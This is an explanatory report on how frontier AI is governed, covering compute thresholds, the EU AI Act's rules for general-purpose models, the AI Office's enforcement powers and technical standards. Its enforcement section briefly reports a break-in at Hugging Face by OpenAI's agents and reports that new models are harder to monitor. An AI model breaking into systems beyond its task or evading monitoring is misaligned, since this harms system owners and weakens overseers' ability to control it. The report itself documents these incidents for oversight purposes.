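# How treaties, standards, export controls and national laws govern frontier AI

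## Levels of authority, kinds of rule and the claim to be tested

Frontier AI governance consists of the laws, regulations, treaties, technical standards and public promises that apply to companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. No single authority makes these rules. A developer in San Francisco must follow the rules of California, the US federal government and, if it sells in Europe, the European Union. Its home government may also have signed international declarations on AI. Some of the rules carry large fines, while others depend on the good faith of whoever signed them.

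Most of the rules are recent. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to notify the US government of very large training runs. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The EU's AI Act became law in 2024, and its duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. California enacted its law on frontier developers in September 2025.

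### What counts as a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Beyond that, definitions differ, and *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists three in use. One counts a model as frontier if it matches or exceeds the most advanced models of the day. Companies adopted this definition in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit. Another covers models whose capabilities could pose severe risks to public safety. Both are hard to write into a statute because nobody can apply them until a model has been built and tested.

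Legislatures have mostly used the amount of computation in training to decide which models to regulate. California's law, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, adaptable model whose training took more than 10^26 operations. A company that has trained or started training one is a "large frontier developer", with heavier duties, if it and its affiliates together had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. The EU's threshold is ten times lower. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and it requires the provider to assess and reduce that risk.

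### How training compute is counted

A model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts step by step. Training compute is the total number of additions and multiplications this takes. It is like the distance a car has covered, not its speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second. At full speed, it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week, so 10,000 such chips would take about a year to reach California's threshold. In practice they would take longer, because chips never run at full speed throughout.

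The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines on general-purpose models, offers developers two ways to make the estimate. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips (N), the seconds they ran (L), their peak speed (H) and the share of that speed they achieved (U):

C = N × L × H × U

One image model took 200,000 chip-hours on chips with a peak of 300 trillion operations a second. At 50 percent utilisation that comes to about 10^23 operations. The other method starts from the model itself. For many large language models,

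C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, the fragments of text in the training data. The six comes from roughly two operations per parameter when the model processes a token and four more when the training program works out the corrections. A model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens comes out at 7.5 × 10^22, less than a hundredth of the EU's systemic-risk line. Providers may use any method that they judge accurate to within 30 percent.

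Deciding what computation to include is harder than the multiplication. If a developer generates 100 synthetic examples and trains on the best ten, the Commission wants the computation used to generate all 100 included in the total. It leaves out safety testing, failed experiments and the training of a larger "parent" model whose outputs teach a smaller one. California counts the original run plus any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. Heim and Koessler advised against counting those later stages, arguing that fine-tuning usually added only about 1 percent. That advice looks weaker now. According to ITHome's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese-language news report of 5 December 2026, Anthropic's chief scientist Jared Kaplan argues that large-scale reinforcement learning can markedly raise a model's abilities without making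 the underlying model better at predicting text.

Such a number is useful because developers can estimate it before training starts, and a cloud provider can check it without seeing the model. It also tracks cost, which keeps small companies out of scope, and it correlates with capability. Heim and Koessler nonetheless call it an imperfect proxy for risk and recommend it only as a first filter. They say a model that crosses the threshold should come to a regulator's attention, and tests of the model should then determine which precautions it needs.

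A fixed compute threshold can also become outdated, by covering too many models or too few. The compute used to train the largest models is growing about fourfold a year, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will be above the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. Epoch AI, a research group, concluded that regulators would have to raise such thresholds or cope with a large number of qualifying models. But developers also learn to build capable models with less compute. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations, many of them far fewer. If Anthropic counts operations as California does, the state's duty to publish a transparency report with each new frontier model does not apply to most of those releases. California's Department of Technology must recommend by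 1 January 2027, and annually after that, whether to update the definitions.

The thresholds that *Beyond Training* (2026) compares have two further weaknesses. They do not count inference, the computing a model does when people use it. The paper estimates that a system trained with only 10^24 operations might match one trained with 10^26 if it samples many answers and reasons at length. Developers also report the training figures themselves, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds the same reliance on self-reporting in every jurisdiction it examines.

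### Four levels of authority

Rules on frontier AI come from four levels. At the state level, California and other US states have laws, and the lead sponsors of three state laws issued *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly) in September 2026. At the national level, the US government controls exports of advanced AI chips. The regional level here means the EU, which has the AI Act, and the Council of Europe, a separate and larger human-rights organisation. At the international level, nearly 90 countries signed the New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact in February 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Heed Amodei and Altman, frame AI regulations now*.

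The levels overlap, and in the US, federal law can displace state law, which is called preemption. Congress can displace every state rule on a subject, or it can choose floor preemption, which displaces only the state rules weaker than the federal one. The choice belongs to Congress, as Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank, said in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026). A president can order federal agencies to challenge state laws, as Trump did in December 2025, but his order did not itself repeal any of them.

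There is no such procedure between countries. A government that wants to influence developers elsewhere can write an extraterritorial rule, which applies to conduct outside its territory. According to the legal publisher Chambers, the EU's duties apply to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever that provider is established. A large Californian company can avoid them by staying out of the EU market, but few would want to.

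### Binding and non-binding rules

A binding instrument is a law, regulation or treaty in force that creates legal duties for those it covers. A non-binding instrument, such as a declaration, accord, code or standard, creates no legal duty by itself. Lawyers need this distinction, but instruments within each category vary considerably. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) instead proposes judging an instrument by the degree to which it creates a legal duty, how precise that duty is, and how much authority anyone other than the parties has to interpret or enforce it.

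How binding a rule is, how precise it is and how much authority others have to interpret it can vary independently. The Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, is vague about what it forbids, yet Abbott and colleagues treat laws of this type as nearly equal to the most precise ones, because courts have the authority to interpret them case by case. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a security agreement between the Cold War blocs, was moderately precise and explicitly not binding. Rules can also become more detailed over time. The 1985 convention on the ozone layer was binding but consisted mostly of general appeals for action, and two years later governments added the Montreal Protocol, which set out detailed obligations.

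AI rules vary in the same way. In September 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies signed an accord at the White House, described in its text as "morally binding". According to *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), the accord leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose sanctions. It therefore ranks low on the first and last of the three questions. A voluntary text can still become enforceable if it is written into a contract. The risk management framework of the US standards institute NIST is not binding in itself, but National Law Review describes it as an increasingly common baseline in procurement and contracts. California goes further by requiring each large frontier developer to write, publish and comply with its own safety framework.

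None of this measures how demanding a rule is or how well anyone obeys it. Abbott and colleagues deliberately left both out of their definition. A declaration can have the same content as a treaty, and states can ignore treaties.

Treaties bind states in stages. A government that signs a treaty approves the text, but until it ratifies, its only duty is not to defeat the treaty's purpose. It accepts the full obligations when it ratifies, usually after its parliament has agreed. Many treaties take effect only once a set number of states have ratified them. The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases in 1998 but never ratified it, so the protocol's emission targets never bound the country.

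### The claim and how to test it

Many people describe the development of frontier AI as an unregulated race. Alan Finkel's commentary *Can Trump and Xi cooperate to guide humanity through the AI revolution?* (September 2026) blamed the crisis over AI safety on "unregulated competition between technology companies and between the US and China". Senator Bernie Sanders made a narrower complaint on 2 December, accusing Congress of letting companies develop and deploy AI "without even the most basic safeguards", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026). States and the EU also legislate, so Sanders could be right about Congress even if Finkel's broader claim is wrong.

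The opposite complaint is that there are too many rules. In March 2026 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said a "growing patchwork of 50 different state regulatory regimes" threatened innovation, AP reported. The count of laws only partly supports this. According to Commonplace's *The Patchwork Myth*, an essay sceptical of preemption, states enacted 276 AI-related laws between 2023 and 2025, and 33 of them regulated how private businesses develop or use AI. Most of the rest funded research or set up task forces, for example. The total has since grown, and the trade association CCIA found that state regulation was still expanding in December 2026 (Jones 2026, *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*).

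This report takes the claim that frontier AI is "unregulated" to mean that no binding rule in force requires frontier developers, because of what they build, to take specific steps against severe risks, with an outside body to check compliance and a penalty for failure. General laws, such as those on tax and fraud, do not count against the claim because they apply to every company. Companies' own policies and bills that have not passed do not count either. A single instrument that meets all the conditions would refute the claim.

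Someone who holds the claim could concede that such a law exists but reply that the race goes on exactly as before. Testing this more serious position requires a different kind of evidence, a case in which a rule changed what a developer trained or released, or when. One candidate is the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with US export controls, which Fortune (2026) reported in July. A law that already binds developers may also help to keep them racing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that companies would need a waiver from competition law before they could agree to slow down together, according to Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible, but agreeing to do so may be*.

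The cases can be compared by asking whom each rule binds, what it requires of them, who checks compliance and what follows a breach. In brief, the AI Act binds providers of general-purpose models and places extra duties on those whose models pose systemic risk. These providers must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises them, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to fine them up to 3 percent of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Non-binding instruments often have no one to check compliance and no set consequence for a breach.

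| Case | Level | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models | Regional | Binding |
| Technical standards | National, regional and international | Non-binding by themselves; laws and contracts can give them legal effect |
| California's and New York's laws on frontier developers | US state | Binding from each law's start date |
| Federal preemption of state AI laws | National, against US state | In dispute; an executive order directs agencies, but the power to preempt lies with Congress |
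| US export controls on AI chips | National, with extraterritorial reach | Binding |
| China's rules for AI developers and its export controls | National | Binding |
| White House accord and voluntary testing | National | Non-binding |
| Council of Europe's AI treaty | Regional, open to other states | Not yet in force; will bind only states that ratify |
| US–China talks, the United Nations and proposals for a new body | International | Non-binding, or still a proposal |

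## The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models

Most of the EU's AI Act regulates AI systems, finished products such as a chatbot or a program that sorts job applications. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview page describes four levels of risk for these systems, from banned practices like social scoring down to uses with little or no risk. The chapter that matters most to frontier developers is a separate one on the general-purpose models that many of these products run on, such as OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude.

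According to the European Commission, the Act's duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market, free or for payment. A company also places a model on the market when it builds the model into its own product. The Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, allows an exception for some purely internal uses, but not if the model poses systemic risk.

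### Which models pose systemic risk

In the Act, systemic risk means the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Commission's examples include making chemical or biological weapons easier to develop and losing control of an autonomous model. Article 51 (European Commission consolidated text) classifies a model as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", roughly those of the most advanced models at the time. The Commission can also classify a model this way if it decides that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent.

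A model above the threshold of 10^25 operations is presumed to be a systemic risk unless its provider proves otherwise, so the Commission does not have to show that the model is dangerous. The Commission must change the threshold if better algorithms or hardware make it outdated. It can do this through a delegated act, a piece of secondary law that the European Parliament and the member states can block but do not have to approve. The threshold was still 10^25 in the version of the Act dated 27 July 2026.

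Article 52 gives a provider two weeks to notify the Commission after its model crosses the threshold, or after the provider learns that it will. The two weeks will often start before training ends. According to Recital 112 of the Act, a provider can know beforehand whether its model will cross the threshold, because large training runs take considerable planning and the provider has to allocate computing power in advance.

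The provider can try to rebut the presumption in the same notification by arguing that the model's specific characteristics make it an exception that poses no systemic risk. The Commission must reject arguments that are not sufficiently substantiated, and the model then stays in the category.

The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk when no provider has notified it of the model. It can do so on its own initiative or after a formal alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. The Commission's 2024 guidance says that a model below the compute threshold may still pose systemic risk because of, for example, its reach or the software tools around it. This partly answers the objection that a compute threshold misses models that become powerful by other means, although someone must first notice the model. A provider must wait six months before asking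 the Commission to reconsider a designation, and must give new reasons. The Commission must also publish and update a list of models with systemic risk.

### What providers must do

Article 53 applies to all providers of general-purpose models, including models far below the frontier. A provider must keep technical documentation on how it trained, tested and evaluated the model, and hand it over if the AI Office or a national authority asks. It must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including by detecting and respecting rights holders' opt-outs from text and data mining. It must also publish a summary of the content it used for training, following a template from the AI Office.

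Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights and architecture details do not have to produce the two kinds of documentation. They still need the copyright policy and the public summary. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

Article 55 sets out the safety duties, which apply only to models with systemic risk. The European Commission summarises them as evaluating the model, assessing and mitigating systemic risks, reporting serious incidents and ensuring adequate cybersecurity. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes risks ranging from cyberattacks and incidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials to models that manipulate people, undermine their fundamental rights or escape human control. The Commission has issued a template for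 the incident reports, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*.

These duties are more like those of a factory owner who must manage hazards than those of a drug company that needs a licence for each product. A developer does not need the Commission's approval to release a model. It carries out the assessment itself, and the Commission can check it.

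Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission. Models released since 2 August 2025 have had to comply from the start.

### The Code of Practice

The Act does not specify how to evaluate a model or how much risk is too much. Much of that detail is in the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that the Commission published in July 2025. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is relevant only to providers of models with systemic risk.

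A company that signs this chapter agrees to write a safety framework, which states in advance how much risk the company will accept and what it will do as a model approaches that level. For each model, the company then identifies the risks, tests for them and compares the results with its own limits. If the risk is too high, it must add safeguards or hold the model back. It sends the AI Office a report on this work by the time it releases the model.

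The chapter also calls for independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find a qualified evaluator. Signatories must protect the model's weights from theft and report serious incidents by fixed deadlines. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and up to 15 days for some other harms. The weak point is that companies write their own limits on acceptable risk. The AI Office can challenge a limit that looks too generous, but the Code does not set a common figure.

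Euronews (2025) reported that the first list of signatories had 26 companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI. A newer list from the European Commission has 21 names, compared with 28 on an earlier Commission list. None of the companies that dropped off is a frontier developer, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are on both lists.

Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Code's safety and security chapter, so it has to show in other ways that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. It criticised the rest of the Code for "overreach", according to TechInformed. Meta refused to sign the Code at all. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, wrote that the Code created legal uncertainties and went far beyond the Act, according to TechRepublic's *Europe's New AI Rulebook*. TechInformed found no Chinese companies on the first list of signatories, and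 DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the newer one.

A company has the same duties under the Act whether or not it signs the Code, but signing affects how it can prove that it complies. A signatory can point to the Code. A company that has not signed, such as Meta, must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance" for each duty. Neither gets a legal presumption of compliance, which the Act reserves for companies that follow a harmonised European standard.

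Signing may also reduce a fine, because Article 101 requires the Commission to take commitments under the Code into account when it sets one. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could also expect less scrutiny. But signing also gives the AI Office a detailed set of commitments to judge the signatory by.

### The AI Office's powers

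The duties applied for a year before the Commission could enforce them. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand information, examine models, order changes and impose fines, mostly through the AI Office. The Commission plans to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" with providers and use its formal powers where these are not sufficient, according to *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, an answer on its help site.

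Under Article 91, the Commission can require a provider to supply the documentation it must keep and any other information needed to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the fines for a misleading answer.

Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model if a provider's answers to its questions are not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Scientific Panel. It must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, but it does not need the provider's consent.

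The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission ask for a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, and for every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also require the provider to turn off logging, which stops the provider from seeing what the evaluators test. It may appoint outside experts, but must first consider their ties to AI companies, including any contracts from at least the previous 12 months.

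**Corrective measures.** Article 93 allows the Commission to ask a provider to bring its documentation or copyright policy into line. It allows the Commission to request measures against a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", which makes the evaluation the most important step for safety. If a provider offers commitments during talks, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

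The same article lets the Commission restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The step must be necessary and appropriate. The text does not explicitly require an evaluation, though a court would probably expect strong evidence. Withdrawal works best for a model that runs on its provider's servers. A recall would achieve little once people have downloaded the weights of an open model.

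**Fines.** The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, fails to answer a request properly, ignores a corrective measure or refuses access for an evaluation. A misleading answer to an initial request can therefore lead to a fine without an evaluation or a corrective measure first. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

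Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The Court of Justice of the European Union can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission generally has five years from the breach to act, and each investigative step restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years.

This procedure would be too slow in an emergency, so the implementing regulation also allows interim measures. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, the Commission can keep a model off the market after only an initial finding that the provider has broken the rules.

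### How the AI Omnibus divided enforcement

The AI Omnibus, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amended the Act in July 2026. The Commission alone already enforced the rules for models. The Omnibus changed how the AI Office and the member states divide enforcement for the systems that companies build on those models.

Under Article 75, as amended, the AI Office supervises an AI system if one company, or companies in the same group, developed both the system and the general-purpose model it runs on. The Office also supervises AI in very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most other systems. The AI Office therefore supervises OpenAI's own chatbot, while a French authority supervises a recruitment tool that a French company builds on an OpenAI model. If the French authority cannot get the information it needs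 about the model, it can ask the AI Office, which has 30 days to supply whatever information the Office considers relevant.

National authorities still supervise some systems even if one company made both the model and the system. These include AI in critical infrastructure, the administration of justice and regulated products such as medical devices, along with certain systems that police, border authorities and banks provide. The Omnibus's stated reason is that some of these areas already have specialised supervisors. National authorities can ask the AI Office to look into a suspected breach by a company that the Office supervises, and the Office has four months to say whether it will act.

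The Omnibus also postponed large parts of the Act because, according to its recitals, late technical standards and slow preparations in the member states had made compliance more burdensome than lawmakers expected. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* gives the new dates for high-risk systems, those used in sensitive areas such as hiring and education.

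| Rules | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties of model providers | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's enforcement powers over model providers | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk systems in areas such as hiring and education | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

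While the Omnibus was still under negotiation, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* pointed out that the delay would not affect the powers over models. News reports that the EU has "delayed the AI Act" are misleading about frontier developers, because the rules for them took effect on schedule.

### Enforcement so far

Since 2 August 2026, the EU has had a binding rule that requires frontier developers to act against severe risks, with an outside body to check compliance and a penalty for failure. The claim that frontier AI is "unregulated" is therefore false. Whether the race to develop it continues as before depends on how the Commission uses its powers.

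The AI Office sent its first formal information requests within a month. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August, while a law firm's article on the legal site Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely because Mätzler's firm represents model providers and 29 August was a Saturday.

The documents were titled "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, companies do not have to answer a "simple" request about an AI system, but model providers must answer requests under Article 91. Providers of models with systemic risk also received questions about their duties under Article 55.

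According to Mondaq, one set of requests covered safety, security, independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but its executive vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models.

Another set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. By then, the duty to publish a summary had applied for more than a year. Some of these companies may offer only older models, for which the deadline is August 2027, but given how many companies were involved, many smaller providers seem to have paid little attention to the rules before the Commission could enforce them.

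In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents, including a break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, according to a report by the news site Rapporteur summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

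As far as is publicly known, by early December 2026 the Commission had not fined a company, formally evaluated a model, or ordered one to be changed or withdrawn. It had used only the first of its formal powers. Four months is a short time for a regulator that must gather evidence and hear the company before imposing a fine. Still, there is no public evidence yet that the Act has stopped or delayed the release of a frontier model.

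### Who checks what companies declare

Much of the Act depends on information from companies, which calculate their own training compute, test their own models and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. In an open letter to EU leaders in November, three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, argued that the EU should build the capacity to verify companies' claims, including those about compute and test results. They also urged the Commission to follow its information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. Uuk reports that two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined them.

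The law already allows much of this checking. An evaluator with access to a model's weights could repeat the company's safety tests and look for dangerous abilities that it had missed or left out. Checking a compute figure would mostly mean comparing the company's records with its cloud provider's. Both tasks take skilled staff, and the AI Office has few. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the evaluation unit at 36 people.

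*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) cites similar figures from a Commission official, who said the AI Office had 145 staff in six teams, including 38 in AI safety and 34 in regulation and compliance. The Commission has proposed 38 more enforcement posts, but they depend on the EU's 2027 budget. According to Lawfare, Pour Demain recommends having at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone.

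Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, another group that campaigns for strict enforcement, told Soares that the AI Office should concentrate its limited staff on the few companies with the most capable models. This seems sensible, since the office would probably learn more about severe risks from one thorough evaluation of a frontier model than from dozens of letters about missing data summaries. Touzet also argued that the first three to six months would influence enforcement for years.

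The Commission has more faith in cooperation. It says that most of the relevant providers have signed the Code and are applying it, and that the dialogues help them improve how they assess and reduce risks. Companies may well share more in an informal conversation than in a legal dispute. But outsiders cannot see what the AI Office asked for in these talks or what a company changed as a result, so they have to trust both the Commission's account and the company's. The AI Office also has channels for whistleblowers and for companies that build on a model, who could supply information that the provider would not volunteer.

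### The dispute with the US government

Most of the companies that build frontier models are American, and the US government has objected to the rules from the beginning. Bertuzzi reported that when the Commission confirmed the Code in August 2025, the Trump administration accused it of forcing American companies to sign. EU officials had told journalists that companies were free to decide, according to TechInformed, and Meta's refusal to sign supports that claim. The American complaint still has some basis, because a company that doesn't sign has to prove its compliance by other means and may face closer scrutiny.

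The threats have mostly concerned other EU laws. In July 2026, the Commission announced it would fine Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large online platforms. Soares reports that Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". Any large fine under the AI Act would probably draw the same reaction, since it too would most likely fall on an American company.

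When enforcement began, Virkkunen defended the AI Act, saying that it gave innovators "legal certainty while protecting the public interest", Help Net Security reported. Researchers and campaigners had urged her and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen to use the new powers "with confidence and resolve", arguing that the system would lose credibility without penalties in appropriate cases. The Commission still questioned OpenAI and Anthropic in November, despite Trump's warning. But a request for information puts little burden on a company, and the Commission has yet to show that it would fine an American developer or keep its model off the European market.

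## Technical standards and how they acquire legal force

A technical standard is a document that describes an agreed, repeatable way of doing something, such as testing whether a toy is safe or recording an AI system's faults. The harmonised standards that the AI Act favours over the Code of Practice are one kind. Most standards start out voluntary, and they become binding when a law or a contract refers to them.

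### Who writes standards and who votes

The main international committee for AI is SC 42, a joint committee of ISO and IEC, whose members are national standards bodies. By July 2026 it had published 44 standards and was working on 48 more, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité. Each participating country has one vote. A draft passes if two-thirds of those voting approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against it. Technology companies have no vote, but their employees join national delegations and help write the text.

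In Europe, CEN and CENELEC have members in 34 countries and run a joint AI committee, JTC 21. It adopts some international standards from SC 42 and writes others to support EU law, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence*. National bodies vote here too, and larger countries' votes count for more, according to *How we work*, a guide by CEN/TC 278, a CEN committee on transport systems. If the Commission requested the standard, CEN-CENELEC's *Voting policy* requires a second count of only the "Blue-type Members", which are the bodies from the EU and the wider European Economic Area. Their vote prevails if the two counts differ, so British and Turkish votes cannot push through a standard that these members reject.

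NIST, a US government agency, drafts a text, collects public comments and decides for itself what to publish. Its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework advises organisations on how to identify, measure and manage risks. The American vote in ISO belongs to ANSI, a private body, rather than to NIST.

China's committee for cybersecurity standards, TC260, works under government supervision. Most of its standards are recommendations, but the Chinese government can also issue mandatory ones. A mandatory standard on labelling AI-generated content, developed through TC260, took effect in September 2025. Mandatory standards bind companies directly, without the steps that a European or American standard needs to gain legal force.

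### Presumption of conformity under the AI Act

A harmonised standard begins with a request from the Commission. Experts nominated by the national bodies write a draft, and anyone with an interest can comment on it during a public enquiry. The national bodies then vote. According to CEN-CENELEC's *European Standards*, a draft with 100 percent approval goes straight to publication, while the committee reworks any other draft and puts it to a second vote. Every member country must then adopt the standard and withdraw conflicting national standards.

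A published standard gains legal effect under the AI Act only when the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal, after checking that it covers what the Act requires. Under Article 40, a company that follows the standard is then presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this moves the burden of proof to the authorities.

Article 17 of the Act will require a company that sells software for sorting job applications, for example, to have a quality management system, meaning written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its product. If the company follows the cited standard on quality management, EN 18286, an authority that suspects a breach has to show that the company's system falls short. The company may ignore the standard, but it then has to prove compliance by other means. Following EN 18286 proves nothing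 about the quality of the company's training data, which another article and standard cover.

The EU's Court of Justice ruled in James Elliott Construction (2016) that harmonised standards form part of EU law. In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission argued that this is true only of standards it has cited. Parliament and the member states can object to a standard after citation, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

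### Statutes, contracts and trade law

A statute can also name a standard directly. Texas's 2025 AI law offers a defence to a company that finds and fixes its own violation, if it also substantially follows NIST's guidance on generative AI or another recognised framework. Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, offered a similar defence and named both NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on managing AI. California's law on frontier developers is less demanding about standards. A large developer must describe how it incorporates national and international standards into its safety framework, but the law does not specify which ones.

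Government procurement can make a standard binding without a new law. An agency writes the standard into a tender, and the contract then requires the winning supplier to comply. National Law Review notes that such requirements often spread from federal contracts to the wider market. A bank that buys an AI service can insist on the same terms. The customer can enforce these terms, usually by ending the contract or claiming damages, or overlook a breach, and the public has no say in that choice.

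World Trade Organization rules bind governments, not companies. Under Article 2.4 of the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, a government that regulates a product must base its rules on relevant international standards, unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate for its aim. Peru won a case against the EU under this article in 2002. An EU regulation had reserved the name "sardines" for a single species, while the international food standard allowed other species to be sold under that name with a qualifier.

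The rule is weaker for AI than it looks. It covers goods, but many people use frontier models as an online service, which falls under a different agreement. The exception for inappropriate standards also gives governments a good deal of room to depart from them. And the WTO's appeals body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019, so a government that loses a dispute can block the ruling by appealing. Still, the rule gives companies and governments a reason to care about SC 42's standards, since a country that departs from an international standard may have to justify doing so.

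### What an ISO/IEC 42001 audit checks

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It describes a management system for AI, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines that an organisation follows to control how it develops or uses AI. Any organisation can apply it, from a hospital that buys one diagnostic tool to a frontier developer. Companies that want a certificate hire a certification body, because ISO does not issue certificates. Another standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for these bodies.

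Suppose a developer wants a certificate for its chatbot business. It first decides the scope, which can leave out other parts of the company. It writes an AI policy, assesses the risks and considers how the chatbot could affect people and society. It then states which of the 38 controls in the standard's annex it applies and explains why it leaves out the rest. The controls cover matters such as data quality, record-keeping and the reporting of concerns.

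The auditor first reviews these documents, then in a second stage interviews staff and samples records to see whether the company does what it has written down. If the company's list of risks includes leaks of personal data, for example, the auditor might ask who is responsible for that risk, which safeguard they chose and when someone last tested it. The company has to correct any serious gap before it gets the certificate, which normally lasts three years with yearly checks.

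The company decides how much risk is acceptable. The auditor checks that it applied its own criteria and does not have to test what the model can do. One developer could refuse to release a model that gives useful help with biological weapons, and another could release a similar model with weak safeguards after following its procedure correctly, yet both could hold the same certificate. The certificate also covers a management system rather than a model, so it can stay valid while the company replaces its chatbot with a far more capable one.

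Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025. In spring 2026, previews of its Mythos model raised concerns about how quickly attackers might exploit software vulnerabilities, according to National Law Review. Customers could learn from the certificate that Anthropic had assigned responsibilities and kept records, but not that a model would have this ability. Assigned responsibilities and records would help an investigator after an accident, but they do not measure the danger beforehand.

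The Commission considered using ISO/IEC 42001 as the standard for Article 17 and rejected it. In its reply to the Ombudsman, it cited "foundational differences" over the concept of risk and the purpose of the management system. ISO defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, which in a management system means uncertainty about the organisation's own objectives, such as meeting a sales target. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. BSI's *EN 18286 and EU AI Act webinar* (2026), a presentation by the British standards body, adds that ISO/IEC 42001 has no equivalent of the regulatory compliance strategy that Article 17 requires. A company with an ISO certificate can probably reuse much of its paperwork, but it cannot rely on the certificate as proof that it complies with the Act.

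### The late European standards

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 for standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. Tristan Marcelin's *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (2026), a European Parliament research note, records that the two bodies missed the first deadline of April 2025 and the extended deadline of August 2025. By October 2026 only one harmonised standard was ready.

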